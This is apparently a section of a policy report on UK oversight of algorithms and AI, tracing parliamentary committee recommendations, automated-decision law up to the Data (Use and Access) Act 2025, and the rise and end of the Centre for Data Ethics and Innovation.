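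In September 2018 the government indicated that it had no plans for a legally binding right to challenge algorithmic decisions, but said the Centre would keep reviewing whether existing rules were adequate. Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, then wrote to Denham asking her to respond directly to the committee's recommendations, including the right to explanation. He found the government's reply "fairly vague" about some of her responsibilities, according to Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*. UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's correspondence includes neither his letter nor a reply from her, so the committee seems never to have published an answer.

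The complaint about partly automated decisions came up again in a Lords debate in February 2020, when a speaker cited the committee's report and said that few highly significant decisions were fully automated, so the law should also cover those in which AI played only a part (Parallel Parliament (2020)). In December 2024 peers debated a bill from Lord Clement-Jones on automated decisions by public authorities. The minister, Baroness Jones, later sent a letter highlighting 14 new Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records (Jones (2025), in *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*).

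Parliament rewrote the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions by algorithm alone on almost any lawful basis, without needing one of the three old exceptions. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must give people information about these decisions and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also addresses rubber-stamping by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful.

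### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender's algorithm gives an applicant a low score, and a clerk confirms the refusal without looking at the file.

In 2018 the applicant's rights depended on whether the clerk had reviewed the file. If the decision counted as solely automated, the lender had to let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the refusal. The applicant could also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, though it was disputed whether this included the reasons for their own refusal. The lender could reply that a person had made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply. The European guidance supported the applicant, but an outsider would have struggled to prove that the clerk had not reviewed the file.

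The committee wanted the two bodies to consider safeguards that would have made the clerk much less important. The applicant could have challenged any significant decision by an algorithm, even if a member of staff had approved it, and sought redress where appropriate. An explanation would have had to be clear enough for a reasonable person to dispute the result. Wachter's sentence about income might have met this test if income was the real reason for the refusal.

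Since February 2026 the applicant has had a stronger argument that the clerk's approval without review is not meaningful involvement. If that argument succeeds, the lender must provide information about the decision and have a person intervene if the applicant asks, but that person can still refuse the loan. The Act does not require a counterfactual explanation, and it has made it easier for the lender to automate the decision. If the clerk spends a few minutes on the file, the lender can argue that these safeguards do not apply, even if the score in effect decided the matter.

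The ICO may make this boundary clearer. In April 2026 Murray told the committee's successor that he was laying regulations to require an ICO code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). The code will explain how organisations should meet their existing duties, but it will not be binding or give applicants new rights.

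## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the committee's part in it

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the Budget of 22 November 2017, thirteen months after the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had proposed a Commission on AI. Five days later, in a white paper on industrial strategy, ministers promised £9 million for a "world-first advisory body" that would review how the UK governed data and AI. The committee called the plan "a welcome initiative" in its 2018 report.

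### From announcement to launch

In January 2018 the digital minister, Margot James, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the CDEI's funding would last at least three years. The CDEI would begin as an official committee inside her department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). She aimed to put it on a statutory footing within two years, meaning that an Act of Parliament would set its duties and powers. She said that once such bodies were independent, every government department would "have to defer to their rulings".

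The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had told the MPs earlier that day that she wanted a deliberative body that made no rulings. Otherwise, she said, organisations would face "two sets of permissions" and would not know whose decisions to follow. James then agreed that the CDEI should advise and leave regulation to the existing regulators.

DCMS set out detailed plans in its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), published in June, and received just over 100 responses. It launched the CDEI on 20 November 2018 to look for risks, opportunities and gaps in regulation, identify good practice, and advise ministers on what action to take.

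The chair was Roger Taylor, who had co-founded the healthcare data company Dr Foster and also chaired the exams regulator Ofqual. SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018) lists eleven other board members. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility scientist Robert Winston, a former chair of the media regulator Ofcom, and executives from data companies. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, who had given evidence to the committee's second inquiry, also joined. Two members, the Bishop of Oxford and Baroness Rock, sat on the House of Lords committee on AI.

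| | Commission on AI, as proposed in 2016 | CDEI, as launched in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Principles for AI, and advice on regulation | Advice on data and AI, in support of both ethics and innovation |
| Home | Alan Turing Institute | DCMS, with civil servants as staff |
| Membership | Experts from many fields, industry, charities and the public | Experts, former regulators, business people and a bishop |
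| Independence | Outside government, with no stated method of appointment | Chair answered to the secretary of state and agreed the yearly programme with them |
| Powers | None requested | None beyond giving advice |
| Permanence | Standing | Interim, with a statutory footing promised |

Both bodies lacked powers and had a mix of expertise on their boards. They differed most in their independence and the duty to write principles. The June draft of the CDEI's terms of reference had included "setting high-level ethical principles", which was close to the Commission's main task. The final version, in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), left this out.

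Taylor described the limits of the job in the Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). He had £2.5 million for the first year and worked two or three days a week. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked what Taylor could do if another department refused to cooperate. Taylor said he could only make the refusal public.

### Where the idea came from

The case for crediting the committee rests on two calls it made in 2016, for a Council of Data Ethics in February and for the Commission on AI in October. In the June 2018 consultation, DCMS wrote that the CDEI "evolves from a manifesto commitment on data ethics" and from wider calls for a new body. A footnote acknowledges the committee's big data report, which made the February call, as a source of the wider calls, along with a 2017 report by the British Academy and the Royal Society and a paper by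 the Royal Statistical Society. The committee's 2016 report on AI appears only in an annex, as one of fourteen publications that had helped to shape the plans.

In their manifesto for the 2017 general election, the Conservatives promised an expert commission on data ethics to advise Parliament and regulators, according to medConfidential's *A first look at the Manifestos*. Hansard records that in July 2017 Lord Ashton of Hyde told peers that ministers could be more specific about timing once they had considered the relevant reports, "particularly the Royal Society and British Academy report".

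The academies had published that report, *Data management and use*, in June. They recommended a set of principles and a "stewardship body" to oversee data governance as a whole. Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the project, explained the reasoning in *Letter from Ottoline Leyser to Lord Patel* (2017). Data protection law covered only personal data, while the regulators for energy, communications, finance and competition each dealt with part of the rest. Problems seemed to go unaddressed until individual complaints reached a critical point. A week after the Budget, Leyser wrote that the CDEI "reflects our recommendations".

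The Centre is closer to the body the academies proposed than to the Commission on AI. The academies wanted a body that would cover data in general and identify gaps between regulators, and the government created one. The Commission would have concentrated on AI and written principles for it.

The Nuffield Foundation's plans probably contributed less. Its proposed convention on data ethics became the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body to which the foundation committed £5 million over five years, according to its *Response to DCMS on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). Leyser expected the convention to consider long-term questions while the CDEI dealt with more immediate problems, so the two developed side by side.

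Part of the CDEI's work came from the Hall–Pesenti review, a report on the UK's AI industry that Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti wrote for the government in October 2017. The review proposed data trusts, which the committee later supported, and from the start ministers committed the CDEI to developing frameworks for sharing data.

Taylor gave the MPs a different account in February 2019. He said the CDEI was a response to issues raised by several organisations, including the Lords committee on AI and the Royal Society, and did not mention the MPs' own committee. But the Lords committee's report cannot have led to the CDEI's creation, because it was published in April 2018, five months after the Budget.

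The committee therefore helped make the case for a national body, but the manifesto and the academies' report were more immediate causes. Even the idea of a council on data ethics had come to the committee from the Royal Statistical Society. The government would probably have created something like the CDEI without the 2016 report on AI.

### Influence on the agenda

When the committee published its second report in May 2018, the CDEI existed on paper but had no chair, board or final remit. The MPs gave it a list of tasks and announced them under the headline "Committee sets the agenda for new algorithmic ethics agency".

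On 10 July 2018 Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, wrote about the CDEI to Jeremy Wright, who had become secretary of state the day before (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Letter from the Chair to Jeremy Wright*, 2018). The consultation was open at the time, and DCMS later listed the committee among those who had responded, so the letter was probably the committee's response.

In September James wrote that the report would "inform our thinking" on the terms of reference and the first work programme, according to Civil Service World. The government accepted many of the recommendations about the CDEI. The Register (2018) implied that this required little of the government, because its reply came so late that ministers could emphasise plans already in motion.

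The terms of reference show little sign of the committee's influence, and DCMS said it had made only "limited changes" to the June draft. The first work programme is better evidence of that influence. In the Budget of October 2018 the government commissioned two studies, one on the use of data to shape what people see online and the other on bias in algorithmic decisions. Taylor told the MPs that the CDEI had prioritised bias, "which I believe the Committee recommended". His remark is not conclusive, because he was speaking to the committee and others had asked during the consultation for similar work on recruitment software and predictive policing. Still, bias had been prominent among the committee's tasks, and Taylor made the connection without being asked.

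### Ethics and innovation in one body

Charities, campaign groups and academics told DCMS that the CDEI might be unable to challenge unethical practice while it kept close links with industry. Some businesses worried instead that it would pay too little attention to innovation.

DCMS answered that the two aims supported each other because clear ethical guidance would give companies confidence to invest and the public confidence to use their products. The department accepted that the CDEI should watch for conflicts of interest, especially over data sharing, and expected it to bring the different sides together. In the Commons, the government argued that ethics and innovation "are not mutually exclusive" (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018).

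This answer works where distrust is holding back a useful product, but it is weaker where a company profits from a practice that harms people, because better ethics would then mean less business. Taylor recognised the problem when Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, asked about paying for ethical work with a tax on technology companies. He said an arrangement in which a regulator's income depended on an industry thriving "would not really work".

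Lamb asked whether the NHS should receive a financial return when companies built products from patient records. Taylor thought this sensible, but did not want patients to miss better diagnosis because officials had spent "months wrangling over a financial contract". The CDEI had to weigh fair terms against the benefits of moving quickly, though it had no power to enforce either. A body concerned only with ethics might have given more weight to fair terms.

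### The review of bias

The committee wanted safeguards against bias to be a critical part of the CDEI's remit, and the CDEI did more on this than on any other task. Its review covered significant decisions about individuals in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. In February 2019 Taylor had agreed with Lamb's suggestion that the review would also cover health, but health was not among the final four areas.

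The CDEI used research by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, on police data analysis. It also commissioned polling, interviewed companies that used algorithms and invited evidence from anyone, according to Research Live's *CDEI calls for transparency and guidance on algorithms*. The pandemic delayed the work, according to SCL's *CDEI* (2020), and the 151-page report came out in November 2020.

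The CDEI warned that organisations could build existing bias into their decisions by relying on algorithms. But it found no clear answer on whether algorithms were more or less biased than people, according to Behr's *New Report Calls for Greater Transparency on the Use of Algorithms*. This supports Durham Constabulary's argument to the committee that critics should compare its algorithm with the officers who would otherwise decide. Without a general answer, an organisation also has to make this comparison for each use.

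The CDEI's main recommendation was a mandatory duty of transparency for every public body that used an algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. The committee, by contrast, had asked for a list of significant algorithms in central government and for explanations to be published by default where people's rights were at stake. The CDEI also wanted clearer guidance on data protection law and suggested a larger role for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) in investigating discrimination by algorithms. The CDEI urged the government to provide "national leadership" and to say who was responsible for tracking progress.

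Ministers had promised to answer the CDEI's substantive recommendations within six months, but they took more than seven. Their reply was an appendix to the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), in which Oliver Dowden thanked the departing Taylor for his work.

The UK government's *Update on algorithmic bias* (2021), which forms the appendix, did not commit ministers to the mandatory duty. Ministers said that officials would develop and pilot transparency measures with the CDEI later that year, which led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). They also reported that the EHRC was writing guidance on discrimination for public bodies and was considering AI as a priority for its next strategy, and that the CDEI would write guidance for councils on using data analysis in children's social care.

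The government also said that a group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss the recommendations, and that a smaller group led by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would look for gaps and training needs. A new purchasing system for AI required suppliers to reduce bias and explain their results, which partly met the committee's request for better rules on buying algorithms. Much of the reply, however, listed things that other bodies were already doing, such as a forum of digital regulators that had begun work in July 2020, before the CDEI published its review.

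### The committee's other tasks

The MPs wanted the CDEI to evaluate audits, codes of conduct, certification and ethics boards "immediately", and to advise on which to prioritise. The government declined to make this the first task, but said it expected the CDEI to share good practice, including codes and standards. Taylor planned to test auditing as part of the bias review, but told the MPs that the CDEI could not audit banks or police forces itself and depended on their cooperation. The subject became a priority only in 2021, under the name "AI assurance", which covers ways of checking that an AI system is trustworthy. That December, three and a half years after the committee's recommendation, the CDEI published a roadmap for building a market in such checks.

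The CDEI and the ICO seem never to have produced the joint report on the GDPR that the committee wanted by May 2019. The timetable was unrealistic for the CDEI, whose board had met only twice by February 2019. The committee had also asked the two bodies to start with the lessons of Cambridge Analytica. The ICO pursued its own investigation. The CDEI came closest to the subject in its February 2020 review of online targeting, which looked at how companies use personal data to decide what people see. Dowden said this work had significantly informed the government's policy on online safety.

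The committee had asked for a review of each main regulator's oversight of algorithms. The CDEI's AI Barometer of June 2020 partly met this request by assessing the opportunities, risks and governance problems of AI in five sectors. It surveyed sectors, whereas the MPs had wanted to know which regulators were doing too little and whether the ICO needed more powers to step in.

The Centre never received a statutory footing. Taylor hoped to address this early in 2020, but told the MPs that in practice it would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because his board would act independently regardless. Ford replied that the UK should set a proper example because other countries might copy it, and Taylor agreed that legislation was the right way to secure independence. His confidence was reasonable while he had a board and a supportive minister. An Act would have mattered once ministers wanted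 something different, because they would have needed Parliament's agreement to abolish the Centre.

The committee got part of what it wanted on reporting to Parliament. Under the June 2018 draft, the CDEI would "report regularly to Parliament" on the state of regulation. In the final version, it would send an annual report to the secretary of state, who would lay it before Parliament. MPs could read the report, but the CDEI answered to the minister. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, had asked on launch day whether it would be accountable to the government or to Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament.

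### The end of the CDEI

The CDEI had three staff in 2018 and 46 in 2021, and its annual budget rose from £2.5 million to £4.5 million over two years, by its own account. It published twelve reports in that time.

The CDEI's purpose changed when Taylor left in 2021. Dowden's letter named three themes for the coming year: data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance. A new board, which techUK described as a "refreshed advisory board", followed that September. The CDEI's work now included helping public bodies carry out data and AI projects. Its role had partly shifted from advising on how to govern technology to helping introduce it, and critics in 2018 had feared something like this.

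In 2023 the government moved the CDEI to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers did not replace the board members when their terms ended that September. In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team of officials within the department. The government closed the department in 2026.

Several bodies now cover the subjects the CDEI worked on. The Government Digital Service runs the ATRS, and the ICO is responsible for the planned code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Neither has the CDEI's task of looking across every sector for gaps in the rules.

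The AI Security Institute is the best-known UK public body working on AI, but it does only part of what the committee intended for its Commission. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests the most capable AI models for serious dangers, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, and studies how to make them safer. This work addresses the committee's concern in 2016 that nobody really knew how to check systems that learn, and the institute has far more technical expertise than the Commission would probably have had. But when ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is also part of the government and has no duty to bring lawyers, philosophers and members of the public together to draw up principles.

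No single UK body does the job that the committee described in 2016. Ministers wrote their own principles for AI in a 2023 white paper and asked the existing regulators to apply them. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closer to the Commission in its independence and range of subjects, but it is charity-funded and has no official role in advising the government.
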